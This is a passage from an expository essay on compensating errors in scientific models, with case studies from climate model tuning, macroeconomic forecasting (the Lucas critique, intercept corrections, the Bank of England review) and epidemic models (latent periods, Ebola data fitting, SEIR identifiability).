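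The global average hides the difference because it combines two hemispheres that had very different amounts of pollution. Most factories and power stations are in the north, so most aerosols are too, while carbon dioxide spreads evenly around the globe. In a model with strong aerosol cooling and a strong cloud feedback, the north cools too much and the south warms too much. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted southern warming from northern warming. The two groups differed clearly on this measure from 1950 to 2000, and the observations were closer to the models with weak feedback and weak aerosol cooling. (A later section turns this into a general test, which is to check an output on which the errors should not cancel.)

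Four of the nine strong-feedback models came from one modeling center, which could have distorted the comparison, but the researchers got much the same result when they repeated it with only one model from each center. Still, the test bears most directly on the aerosols. It is evidence against high sensitivity mainly because, in these models, high sensitivity is consistent with the past only if aerosol cooling is strong.

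Dividing the record by period also exposes the mismatch. *The role of anthropogenic aerosols in the anomalous cooling* (Zhang, Furtado and colleagues, 2021) examines six CMIP6 models with detailed aerosol chemistry. Relative to the late nineteenth century, these models were on average 0.14 °C too cold in 1929–1959 and 0.40 °C too cold in 1960–1990, when sulfur emissions from Europe and North America had grown rapidly. The error was small again after 2000, so a check of total warming from start to finish would have missed most of the earlier error. The researchers attribute the cold period to too much aerosol in the models' air. This is a different fault from making clouds too sensitive to each particle, but either could offset a high climate sensitivity.

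### The same trade-off without tuning

Wang and colleagues suspected that tuning had produced the correlation. Among the 15 models that best matched observed warming, r² was 0.83, compared with only 0.17 among the other 15. This difference is weaker evidence of tuning than it seems, because models selected for having the right total will show trade-offs between its parts whether or not anyone tuned them.

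Knutti had raised another possibility in 2008. Sensitivity and the aerosol effect both depend on how a model represents clouds and rain, so one setting could change both. Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025), in *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, found evidence for this in 262 versions of one American atmospheric model. Each version combined different values of 45 uncertain parameters, and nobody had adjusted any of them to match past warming. The researchers ran the versions with today's sea temperatures and with seas 4 °C warmer, and with aerosol emissions from today and from 1850. The versions with a more positive cloud feedback again had stronger aerosol cooling.

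Their explanation starts with precipitation efficiency, which is how readily a cloud turns its water into rain. The circulation of the atmosphere requires a certain amount of rain, so clouds that rain inefficiently must hold more water to produce it. A cloud with a lot of water is already bright, and adding more hardly brightens it further.

In some versions of the model, clouds rain inefficiently and are therefore thick. Warming adds much more water to them, so they reflect more sunlight and the cloud feedback is less positive. Aerosols also add water, because they make droplets smaller and slower to form rain, but these clouds are already so bright that the extra cooling is small. Their brightness also limits the effect of warming, though less strongly. In versions where clouds rain efficiently, they are thin and gain less water as the planet warms, so the feedback is more positive. Thin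 clouds also brighten easily, so on balance aerosols cool the planet more in these versions.

Thin clouds in a model strengthen both its warming feedback and its aerosol cooling, which push past temperature in opposite directions. A shared cause is normally the best reason to expect errors to cancel, but this one links only the strength of the two responses, not the amount of warming to the amount of pollution. Once the pollution goes, the model keeps its strong feedback and loses the aerosol cooling that used to offset it.

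Song and colleagues used a very simple climate model to test how the physical link between aerosol forcing and cloud feedback affects forecasts. They drew 1,000 pairs of values for the two, first with a correlation of −0.6, then with none, then with +0.6. With the negative correlation, 42 percent of the pairs reproduced observed warming, compared with 28 percent for no correlation and 24 percent for the positive one. But those matching pairs also had a wider spread of future warming than in the other two cases, so the link that makes the record easier to match also makes it less informative about future warming.

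The evidence for the mechanism comes from one family of models, whose clouds gain more water when aerosols increase than clouds in most models do. The analysis also concentrates on latitudes between 50° and 80°. The researchers expect other models to behave similarly because many use the same kind of formula for rain formation. Despite these limits, their result means that a correlation between feedback and aerosol cooling is not enough to show that modelers tuned their models to produce it.

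### Cloud settings inside one model

Offsetting errors also occur within a single model's clouds. Global models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 25 to 300 kilometers wide, much too large to represent individual clouds, so modelers use simplified formulas instead. According to Hourdin and colleagues, clouds cool the planet by a net 20 W/m² or so, with an uncertainty of several watts. But an error of just 1 W/m² in the energy balance typically shifts a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Modelers therefore adjust the cloud formulas until the energy balance is right. In a 2014 survey of 23 modeling centers, 22 reported adjusting parameters for purposes like this.

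Many combinations of settings give a model the right energy balance. In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) made two alternative versions of CM3, a Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory model, by changing uncertain cloud parameters. All three versions had the observed energy balance, and their climates for 1981–2000 were nearly indistinguishable, but their aerosol effects on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 W/m². Over the twentieth century, the original warmed by 0.22 °C, the version with weaker aerosol effects by 0.57 °C, and the version with stronger ones hardly at all. Observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59 °C.

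No one could have told from the three simulations of recent climate alone which version would get the twentieth century's warming right. In the version that did, cloud droplets start turning into rain at a smaller size than observations support, as Hourdin and colleagues point out. Its accurate warming may therefore come from an error in the clouds offsetting an error elsewhere.

Model errors in clouds over the Southern Ocean offset each other more directly. Earlier models simulated too little cloud there and too much absorbed sunlight. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compensating Errors in Cloud Radiative and Physical Properties over the Southern Ocean*, compared newer models with satellite data and found that the reflected sunlight had become much more realistic but the clouds themselves had not. The modeled clouds contained too little liquid water, which made them dimmer, and their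 droplets were too small, which made them brighter. How much light a cloud blocks depends roughly on its water divided by the size of its droplets, so if both are 20 percent too low, the modeled cloud blocks about the right amount of light. But droplet size also affects how easily a cloud rains, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel in the simulated rain.

In *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models*, Rezny and Dommenget (2019) used many altered versions of a simple climate model to test whether tuning improves forecasts. They found that tuning may improve a model's match to the past, but it brings the model no closer to the true physics and does not significantly improve its projections of future change. It also creates new offsetting errors between the model's parts, which get in the way of later improvements. They favor explicit corrections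 to the flows of energy, which are at least easy to see. They describe this as a pilot study, and a full climate model might behave differently.

### The modelers' defense of tuning

Hourdin and colleagues, most of whom build climate models, accept that tuning hides errors but still call some compensation between errors "probably unavoidable and desirable for current models". They reason that a model with the wrong energy balance will settle at the wrong temperature, which will make much else in it wrong, such as its ice and rainfall. The balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a W/m². Modelers cannot reach that accuracy by fixing each part separately, because one common shortcut alone, not recalculating sunlight and heat radiation at every time step, causes errors of several W/m².

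This is a sound defense of tuning a model to the present energy balance to study a climate not too far from the present one. It offers little evidence on whether errors will keep canceling after a large change, and Hourdin and colleagues do not claim that they will. They warn that a model whose overly high sensitivity is balanced by overly strong aerosol forcing will overestimate future warming, because greenhouse gases will dominate. They also recommend rejecting any final tuning that needs parameter values that detailed cloud studies rule out, which would exclude CM3's best-matching version.

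Modelers disagree more about tuning to past warming. In the survey, 35 percent rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30 percent would not consider it at all. An earlier version of the model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C and warmed too much over the century, so the institute openly tuned the next version to about 3 °C. During that work, the sensitivity was at risk of reaching about 7 °C. Schmidt thinks that avoiding 7 °C was probably justified, because plenty of other evidence contradicts it, but that tuning to a specific value within the plausible range is not justified.

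As a remedy, Hourdin and colleagues and Schmidt all favor having modeling centers publish several versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. If the versions simulate the same past but predict different futures, as models A and B do, users can see how much of a forecast depends on the tuning.

### Can anyone tell which part is wrong?

It would be better to find the separate errors and fix them, but the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate modelers mostly can't. O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) sets out the three parts of their argument. First, a model's components interact while it runs, so its output does not divide neatly into contributions from the ocean, the clouds and so on. Second, modelers add quick fixes, which Lenhard and Winsberg call kludges, that improve the performance of the whole model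 as it stands at the time. Third, later components come to depend on these fixes, so they are hard to remove. They conclude that nobody can say how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures.

As evidence, they cited large comparisons of climate models that were meant to trace errors to their sources, a task that was mostly postponed. If they are right, the offsetting-error defence is hard to sustain for any complicated model, because nobody can check that two errors are equal in size without first separating them.

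O'Loughlin answers with cases in which scientists did trace errors. In one from 1995, researchers studied 15 models of the atmosphere and calculated the flow of heat through the oceans that each model implied. In some, heat in much of the Southern Hemisphere flowed north, which is the wrong way. The researchers suspected the models' clouds, and when they repeated the calculation with observed cloud effects, the heat flowed the right way. More recently, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it almost 300 times in different configurations and traced the main cause to the way its clouds responded to aerosols.

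O'Loughlin also offers a different explanation for the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite. The comparisons involved dozens of models that differed in many ways at once, and no single person knew how all of them had been built and tuned. That makes errors hard to trace even if each center understands its own model well. The best results came from small comparisons. In one study of four models, researchers traced the different behavior of one model's ozone to chemical reactions on the surface of particles, which only that model left out.

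These cases refute the claim that tracing errors is impossible. O'Loughlin considers a more modest claim as a possible reply, that scientists can tell which part of a model is at fault but not how much of the error it causes. The cases are weaker evidence against this claim. Anyone who relies on two errors canceling needs to know how large each one is. The 1995 study comes closest to providing these amounts, because replacing one part of a model with observed values measures how much that part matters. This was possible only because satellites had measured the clouds' effect separately.

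### Cleaner air as a test

Zhang and colleagues note that global aerosol emissions have fallen, first because of clean air laws in Europe and North America and later because of cuts in China. This decline, under way since the mid-2000s, provides a test that separates models A and B. Although the two models agree exactly about the past, their predictions differ more than threefold if greenhouse forcing stays at 2.8 W/m² and aerosol forcing falls by a quarter: model A predicts 0.27 °C of warming and model B predicts 0.08 °C.

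Recent temperatures are an imperfect test of a climate model, because the model could get them wrong due to its inputs. The emissions data used for CMIP6 did not properly capture China's cuts in aerosol emissions after 2006. Samset and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, ran eight models with more realistic cuts. They estimate that the cleanup added about 0.07 °C to global warming, with a wide margin of error.

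In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulfur in ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent. Sulfur pollution from ships had been brightening clouds over the North Atlantic and North Pacific for decades. The years 2023 and 2024 were much warmer than most scientists had expected, and researchers disagree about how much of the extra warmth the cleaner fuel caused.

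James Hansen and colleagues argue in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025) that the rule was a major cause. From satellite measurements of reflected sunlight, they estimate that it added about 0.5 W/m² of forcing. They conclude that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has underestimated aerosol cooling and therefore climate sensitivity, which they put at about 4.5 °C. If they are right, the real climate resembles model A. Most simulations of the rule give a forcing closer to 0.1 W/m². Watson-Parris and colleagues (2025) estimated its effect on temperature with a full climate model and found an average of 0.03 °C for 2020–2040, too little to distinguish from natural variation between years.

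Neither result settles the question. A simulation shows a small effect if the model's aerosols affect clouds weakly, and how strongly they do so is what is in dispute. The satellite estimate is ambiguous because clouds can become less reflective when there are fewer aerosols or when the planet is warmer. A darker Earth could therefore be a sign of strong aerosol effects or of a strong cloud feedback, the same two quantities that the twentieth-century record did not separate.

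Other satellite data show that the gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has grown since 2001. Myhre and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, found that models with a low sensitivity, especially below 2.5 °C, fail to reproduce this trend. The contrast between the hemispheres, however, counts against models that combine a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling. A model with a moderate sensitivity could satisfy both tests, but Hansen's group would say that it doesn't explain the heat of 2023 and 2024.

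## Macroeconomic models: forecasts that fail when policy changes

Climate scientists argue about which parts of their models are right because they expect the answer to change the forecast. Some economists, by contrast, say it doesn't matter that a model's parts are wrong if it forecasts well. On that view, nobody has to explain why two errors cancel.

### Judging a model by its predictions

Milton Friedman made the classic case for this view in a 1953 essay. Critics often complained that economic theory rests on false assumptions, for example that business managers calculate exactly which level of output will bring the most profit. Friedman replied that every important theory has false assumptions, because it explains many things with a few factors and ignores the rest. He argued that the assumptions only need to be good enough for the theory's purpose, and that economists can test this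 by checking its predictions.

One of Friedman's examples is the formula for a falling object, which drops about 16t² feet in t seconds. The formula is exact only in a vacuum, and air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. The formula still works very well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but it fails for a feather dropped from the same roof. It also fails for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet, even though the thinner air there is closer to a vacuum. Measuring only how false the vacuum assumption is therefore doesn't show where the formula works.

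This is a good argument, and it gives the offsetting-error defence some support. A forecaster whose predictions have been accurate does not have to justify every false assumption. But Friedman also wrote that the important problem is to specify the circumstances in which a formula works and how large its errors are in other circumstances, and that this specification is part of the theory. People who say that their model's errors cancel usually do not provide this specification.

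Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, argues that Friedman confused three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor, such as air resistance on a ball, has too little effect to matter. A domain assumption specifies where a theory applies. For example, a theory about governments that balance their budgets doesn't apply to a government that runs a deficit. A heuristic assumption is a simplification that makes a theory easier to develop.

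The offsetting-error defence is a negligibility assumption about the combined effect of two errors. The forecaster with the 2035 date admits that each error moves the date by three years and claims only that together they hardly move it. Musgrave suspects that economists under criticism turn negligibility assumptions into domain assumptions and then into heuristic ones, and that nobody notices unless they distinguish the three. The forecaster could do the same. If critics object that the errors would not match if budgets collapsed, the forecaster could reply that the model is meant for a world of steady budgets. If they then object that budgets are unlikely to stay steady until 2035, the forecaster could reply that the model was only ever a first approximation. Both replies are reasonable, but the first makes the date conditional on steady budgets and the second more or less withdraws it.

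### A constant that hides expectations

In his own work on inflation, Friedman examined a model whose domain few people had stated. In the 1960s, many economists thought a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting somewhat higher inflation. They based this on the Phillips curve, a relationship in past data between low unemployment and rapidly rising wages or prices. Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the trade-off would disappear once people expected the higher inflation and allowed for it in their wages and prices.

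Suppose an economist fits this rule to past data, with everything in percent:

inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment.

The true rule is

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment).

Throughout the period the data cover, people expect 2 percent inflation, so the true rule becomes 2 + 2.5 − 0.5 × unemployment, which is exactly the fitted rule. But the fitted rule contains two offsetting errors. It leaves out expected inflation, which makes its output 2 points too low, and its constant is 4.5 instead of 2.5, which makes its output 2 points too high. Fitting the rule to the data created the second error, much as fitting lowered the estimated efficiency of O'Hagan's simple machine to make up for the missing friction.

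Now the government reduces unemployment from 5 to 3 percent and holds it there, and people start to expect the same inflation as the year before.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Fitted rule | Actual inflation | Error from leaving out expectations | Error in the constant | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
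| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −4 | +2 | −2 |

The rule is still right in the first year of the new policy, so an early check would find no error. After that, inflation rises by another point each year, but the forecast stays at 3 percent. A minister who trusted the rule would expect the lower unemployment to raise inflation by only one point in total.

This failure is harder to anticipate than the simple machine's. Users of that machine can tell when the effort exceeds the range of the data. Here the only input is unemployment, and the data may include many years when it was 3 percent. People's expectations have moved outside the range the model was calibrated on, and the model has no variable for them.

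### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that economists should expect this kind of failure whenever they use a fitted model to compare policies. He reasoned that the model's equations describe people's decisions, such as how much a household spends or a firm invests, and that people's best choices depend on the incomes, prices and taxes they expect. Those expectations depend in turn on how the government behaves. A household that has seen every tax cut reversed within a year will treat the next one differently from a household that has seen tax cuts last. A change of policy therefore changes how people make decisions, so the equations fitted under the old policy no longer describe those decisions.

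The premises hold better in some cases than in others. Lucas accepts that some equations drift for other reasons, such as new technology, and does not assume that people immediately understand what a government is doing. If a government changes policy without announcing it or following a pattern, people will learn of the change only gradually, and Lucas thinks nobody can forecast how they will respond.

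Even an economist who had found the exact decision rules people followed under the old policy would have the wrong ones under the new policy. So measuring two errors as equal today does not show that they will stay equal if one of them depends on behavior that a new policy will change.

Lucas shows how large the effect can be with the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their taxes. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect investment by assuming each change was permanent. But governments use these credits to fight recessions, so they intend them to be temporary. A temporary credit is a stronger incentive, because a machine bought at a discount this year would cost full price next year.

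With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas finds that a frequent but always temporary tax credit raises investment about seven times as much as one that firms expect to be permanent. If the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and expects somewhat smaller ratios with more realistic delays.

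Economists had also used most of the major models to test what Friedman and Phelps said about inflation, and every simulation contradicted them. Lucas pointed out that the simulations could not show whether Friedman and Phelps were right. If average inflation is roughly steady while economists collect their data, a fitted model will contain a lasting trade-off whether or not one exists, just as the rule with the constant of 4.5 does.

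Lucas did not dispute that the big models forecast the next few quarters well, but he attributed much of their accuracy to the forecasters' habits. They refitted their equations often and rarely used data from before 1947. If an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its constant by the average error. Accuracy achieved this way is useful, but it is weak evidence that the models can predict what would happen under a different policy.

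### Adding an error to cancel an error

Economists call this last habit intercept correction, because the constant in an equation is also called its intercept. The forecaster leaves the fault in the model and adds a second error in the opposite direction. In the inflation example, a forecaster who saw 4 percent inflation in year 2 instead of the predicted 3 would add a point to the constant and forecast 4 percent for year 3. Inflation that year would be 5 percent, so the forecaster would add another point and forecast 5 percent for year 4, when inflation would be 6 percent. The corrected forecast is always a point too low, but without corrections the error would keep growing.

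Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when such corrections help. The latest forecast error is a mixture of any lasting shift in the economy and random noise that will not recur, and the correction carries both forward. Suppose that the true constant shifted by d just before the latest observation, and that the noise has variance σ². In the simplest case, forecasting one quarter ahead, the mean squared error is

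- d² + σ² without the correction
- 2σ² with it.

The correction removes the shift but adds last quarter's noise to next quarter's. It therefore lowers the expected squared error only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. If nothing has shifted, the correction doubles the variance of the error, and Clements and Hendry show that the increase is even larger at longer horizons. Averaging the last four errors lowers the variance to 1.25σ² in this simple case, but it removes the whole shift only if all four errors came after the shift.

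Clements and Hendry tried this on British data, with a model of earnings, prices and unemployment fitted to the years up to 1979. Margaret Thatcher's government had just taken office, and both its policies and a deep recession may have changed how the three were related. They made forecasts from each quarter up to the start of the 1990s. The table gives their results for earnings, in percent. The last column combines the average error and the spread by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

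| Horizon | Correction | Average forecast too high by | Spread of errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 year | Latest error | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 year | Average of last four | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 years | None | 8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 3 years | Latest error | 3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| 3 years | Average of last four | 4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Both corrections improved the forecasts for one year ahead. For three years ahead, correcting by the latest error removed nearly two-thirds of the bias but made the forecasts so erratic that the typical error grew by about 30 percent. For prices three years ahead, both corrections did worse than no correction.

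A cruder model, which used only recent changes in the three series and left out any long-run relationship between their levels, had a typical error of 7.5 percent for earnings at three years, lower than any in the table for that horizon. The fuller model fit the years before 1980 better, but its forecasts kept reverting toward a relationship that no longer held.

### Why a better forecast may not help with policy

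To simulate a policy, an economist runs a model with and without the policy, then subtracts one result from the other. In a simple rule like the one above, an intercept correction is the same in both runs, so the subtraction removes it.

In the inflation example, correcting the constant to 6.5 after year 3 makes the forecast more accurate but does not improve the estimate of the policy's effect. The corrected rule gives 5 percent inflation if the government holds unemployment at 3 percent, and 4 percent if it lets unemployment return to 5 percent. The difference is one point every year, as it was before the correction. The true difference is one point in the first year, two in the second and three in the third.

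Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, make a similar point about statistical methods that contain no policy variables. They imagine a finance minister who reads the best available forecast and decides on a major policy change. A forecast that extrapolates recent growth would not change when the minister acted, although the economy presumably would.

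They also argue that a model can forecast badly and still be right about a policy's effects, because the cause of the forecast error may be unrelated to the policy. They call this "almost the opposite" of Lucas's conclusion. For example, a model of the tax system may accurately predict how a change in tax rates will affect revenue, yet forecast total revenue badly because consumer spending falls unexpectedly.

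Hendry and Mizon took a model of British consumer spending in the 1960s and 1970s, treated it as the truth, and built a faulty version that left out inflation. The faulty version forecast badly after the 1973 oil crisis. But when they used it to simulate a tax cut that raised incomes by 2.5 percent, its estimate of the effect on spending was close to the true figure. Adding that estimate to a simple statistical forecast reduced the average error over the first four quarters from 2.3 percent to 0.1 percent, but did not improve the forecast over eight quarters.

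This shows that a failed forecast need not discredit policy advice based on the same model. But it doesn't address Lucas's critique, because Hendry and Mizon used the same equations to generate the data before and after the tax cut. Their simulated consumers therefore could not change how they responded to income.

### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

Central banks have to do both jobs, forecasting inflation and judging how interest rates will affect it. In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation had risen far above its predictions. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared its record with those of other central banks. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) in forecasts of inflation one year ahead, in percentage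 points:

| Period | Bank of England | Five other central banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.64 | 0.38 to 1.02 |
| January 2020 to March 2021 | 1.02 | 0.46 to 1.30 |
| April 2021 to September 2023 | 4.60 | 3.07 to 5.01 |

The Bank's typical error in the last period was seven times what it had been before the pandemic. Bernanke mainly blames events that hardly anyone foresaw, including broken supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Gas prices in Britain rose by 520 percent between the start of 2021 and August 2022. Other central banks missed by similar amounts, so the Bank's record is weak evidence that a particular fault in its models caused the errors.

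Bernanke did, however, find faults that could do this kind of damage. COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, fixes long-run inflation expectations at 2 percent, the figure hidden in the constant of 4.5. Inflation in the model therefore eventually returns to 2 percent, and the model tends to predict too quick a recovery from shocks. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank first saw the surge in inflation as temporary because it was too confident that expectations would stay steady. That is plausible, but the Bank's staff were already relying much less on COMPASS and more on other models and their own judgment, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from this assumption.

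The judgments were a kind of intercept correction. For example, members of the committee that sets interest rates believed that high inflation was raising wages more, and for longer, than the models predicted, so they adjusted the forecasts. Each quarter's adjustments usually went on top of earlier ones. Bernanke warns that this practice can "paper over problems with the models" and make the Bank slower to notice that the economy has changed. After enough rounds, a forecast may look sensible even though both the model's error and the adjustment that offsets it are large.

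Bernanke also considers using judgment to cancel an error on purpose. The Bank's main forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, even if the committee disagrees with it. The committee could adjust other parts of the forecast to offset the effect of this assumption. Bernanke sees a significant disadvantage in this, because investors would misunderstand what interest rates the committee thinks are needed. Offsetting errors can therefore do harm even when the overall forecast is right, because people also use its individual parts.

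Among other changes, Bernanke recommends replacing or thoroughly rebuilding COMPASS and basing inflation expectations on evidence instead of assuming that they stay near the target. He also recommends that staff identify the sources of large forecast errors and use alternative scenarios to separate the parts of past errors that came from judgments, from assumptions such as the path of interest rates, and from everything else. This would reveal when large errors cancel to leave a small total, as also happens with errors in different components of energy forecasts.

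The Bank of England (2024) welcomed Bernanke's review. *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Muellbauer, 2024) also welcomed it, said its diplomatic language exposed "some deep-seated failings", and identified a few more.

### How far relationships move

Lucas showed that a change of policy can alter the relationships in a model, but not by how much. If they barely change, a fitted model still forecasts fairly well. Keynesian economists, who had built many of the models Lucas criticized, tried to measure how much behavior had changed with policy. They doubted that such changes explained why inflation and unemployment had risen together in the 1970s.

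Lucas accepted that people usually adapt slowly and that his critique matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts, but relying on this would be a mistake. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people know their income will recover, so their spending immediately falls by less than the model predicts.

The British data that Clements and Hendry studied give some idea of the size of the shifts. In the long-run relationship fitted to data up to 1979, earnings grew by 1.3 percent a quarter for given levels of prices and unemployment. In the one fitted to data up to 1993, they grew by 0.8 percent. By the 1990s, earnings had drifted more than 10 percent from the earlier relationship. But when Clements and Hendry dropped that relationship and kept the equations for short-run changes, also fitted only to the earlier data, these passed tests of stability from 1980 to 1993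 that the full model clearly failed.

One relationship changed enough to ruin the forecasts, while others held up well. This is a single case, and it can't separate the effect of the new government's policies from that of the recession. It does suggest that economists should test a model's relationships one at a time after a policy change, instead of trusting or discarding the whole model.

Lucas's remedy is to estimate how people's decision rules depend on the government's policy rule, then forecast the effect of changing the policy rule. This can work when people understand the new rule and past data show how they behaved under similar ones. Lucas doubted that it could work for the American investment tax credit of 1962, because the policy was new and nobody knew what firms had expected. Someone forecasting the effect of the first cap on research budgets would have the same difficulty.

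## Epidemic models: the same early curve, different advice on control

Epidemiologists face this problem at the start of almost every new outbreak. Governments want to know what closing schools or isolating the sick will achieve, but the only data were collected before anyone had tried either.

Much of the advice depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is its value at the start, before anyone is immune or takes precautions, and the effective reproduction number, Rₜ, is its value at a later time t. Epidemiologists usually infer both from how fast cases grow. To do so, they also need the latent period, which is the time between catching an infection and becoming infectious, and the infectious period, during which a person can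 pass it on.

### A missing latent period

Suppose infections grow by 10 percent a day and people are infectious for 5 days on average. In the simplest standard model, SIR, people go from susceptible to infectious to recovered, with no latent period. In this model the reproduction number is 1 plus the daily growth rate times the infectious period, or 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

If the disease also has a latent period averaging 5 days, each round of infections takes longer, so each person must infect more people to produce the same daily growth. The SEIR model, which adds an "exposed" stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious, gives (1 + 0.1 × 5) × (1 + 0.1 × 5) = 2.25.

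Both models fit the early curve perfectly, but they differ about what happens if the government reduces transmission by 40 percent.

| | No latent period | 5-day latent period |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number before the cut | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Reproduction number after the cut | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Daily change in infections after the cut | −2% | +3% |
| Daily infections 60 days later, starting from 1,000 | 300 | 7,000 |
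| Cut needed to stop the growth | 33% | 56% |

(The daily infections assume that growth settles at its new rate immediately and that few people become immune.)

If the latent period is real, the SIR model has two offsetting errors. Omitting the latent period is a structural error that makes infections grow too fast for any given reproduction number. Fitting the model to the data then makes the reproduction number too low, which slows the growth by exactly enough to match the data. A policy that cuts transmission lowers the reproduction number but doesn't change the latent period, so the errors stop cancelling as soon as the policy begins.

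Unlike more weeks of early case counts, records of who infected whom would reveal the problem, because the average time from one person's infection to the infections they cause is 5 days in the first model and 10 in the second. *Anchoring the mean generation time in the SEIR to mitigate biases* recommends building this average into the model to reduce errors in R₀.

### How long people stay infectious

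Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, showed that leaving out the latent period always lowers the estimate of R₀. They also examined the standard models' assumption that an infectious person has the same chance of recovering each day, however long they have already been infectious. If the average infectious period is 5 days, this assumption implies that 18 percent of people recover within a day and 5 percent are still infectious after 15 days. For most real infections, infectious periods cluster much more closely around the average.

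This assumption can greatly change the estimate of R₀. In one of their examples, infections grow by about 27 percent a day, and the latent and infectious periods each average a week. Their formula gives an R₀ of about 8.5 if both periods vary as in the standard models and about 15 if they are the same for everyone. They claim in the abstract that the standard assumption always makes R₀ too low, but their results show this only for fast growth. In the slower example above, making both periods exactly 5 days lowers R₀ from 2.25 to 2.1.

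Wearing and colleagues also fitted models to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. An SIR model and an SEIR model with more realistic latent and infectious periods produced similar curves, but the first gave an R₀ of 3.74 and the second 35.9. Preventing such an outbreak with a perfect vaccine would require vaccinating 73 percent of the school according to the first estimate and 97 percent according to the second.

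The higher figure is hard to believe for influenza, and Wearing and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the small population. The figure also changed a lot with the number of days of data they used. The SIR estimate was the same whether they stopped at the peak or used more of the outbreak, but this doesn't show it was right, because the SIR model leaves out influenza's known latent period.

Even when R₀ is right, the standard assumption can make isolation look more effective than it is. If health workers isolate everyone who is still infectious after 5 days, and everyone is infectious for exactly 5 days, isolation achieves nothing. In a standard model with the same average, it removes 37 percent of infectious time, because a minority would have stayed infectious much longer. Wearing and colleagues found the same bias in simulations of isolation in a population of a million. The bias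 can reverse for quarantine of people who may have been exposed. If the latent period is long compared with the quarantine, too many people in the standard model leave quarantine before they become infectious, so quarantine looks less effective than it is.

### False confidence from running totals

In the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many modelers fitted their models to the total number of cases so far instead of new cases each week. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested this practice on simulated outbreaks whose true R₀ they knew. They created 500 data sets at each of three levels of reporting noise and fitted a model to both kinds of count.

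The estimates of R₀ were about right on average with either weekly counts or running totals. But the 99 percent confidence intervals from running totals contained the true value only about 25 percent of the time. If a clinic reports 20 cases too many in one week, every later total is also 20 too high, but the fitting method treats each total as separate evidence. Totals also look smooth because an overcount in one week can offset an undercount in the next, so the method underestimates the noise.

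Published Ebola estimates show a similar pattern. According to the review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, the typical confidence interval for R₀ was about 85 percent narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts. That comparison covers only 16 estimates, and the models differed in other ways too.

King and colleagues recommend fitting models that include chance to the raw weekly counts, then checking whether simulated outbreaks resemble the real one. When they did this for Ebola with an SEIR model, the simulations followed the overall trend but varied more from week to week than the real counts in Guinea and Liberia. They suspected the cause was the model's assumption that everyone mixes evenly, because maps showed scattered local hotspots. That assumption also affects advice on control, because hotspots suggest that restricting travel might help, and their model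 could not represent travel restrictions.

### What one curve cannot identify

A model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the data. *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen, 2026) proves that the SEIR model's parameters are not identifiable even from perfect counts of infectious people. Swapping the latent and infectious periods and adjusting the starting numbers produces exactly the same curve.

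In their example, the true latent period averaged 3.3 days and the true infectious period 10 days. They ran a common fitting program from a million starting guesses, and about 80 percent of the runs ended with the two periods swapped. An alert modeler could have rejected that answer, because it requires 2.1 times as many susceptible people as the population has people. But this check can fail when an unknown share of infections goes unreported, because the curve no longer determines how many people are susceptible.

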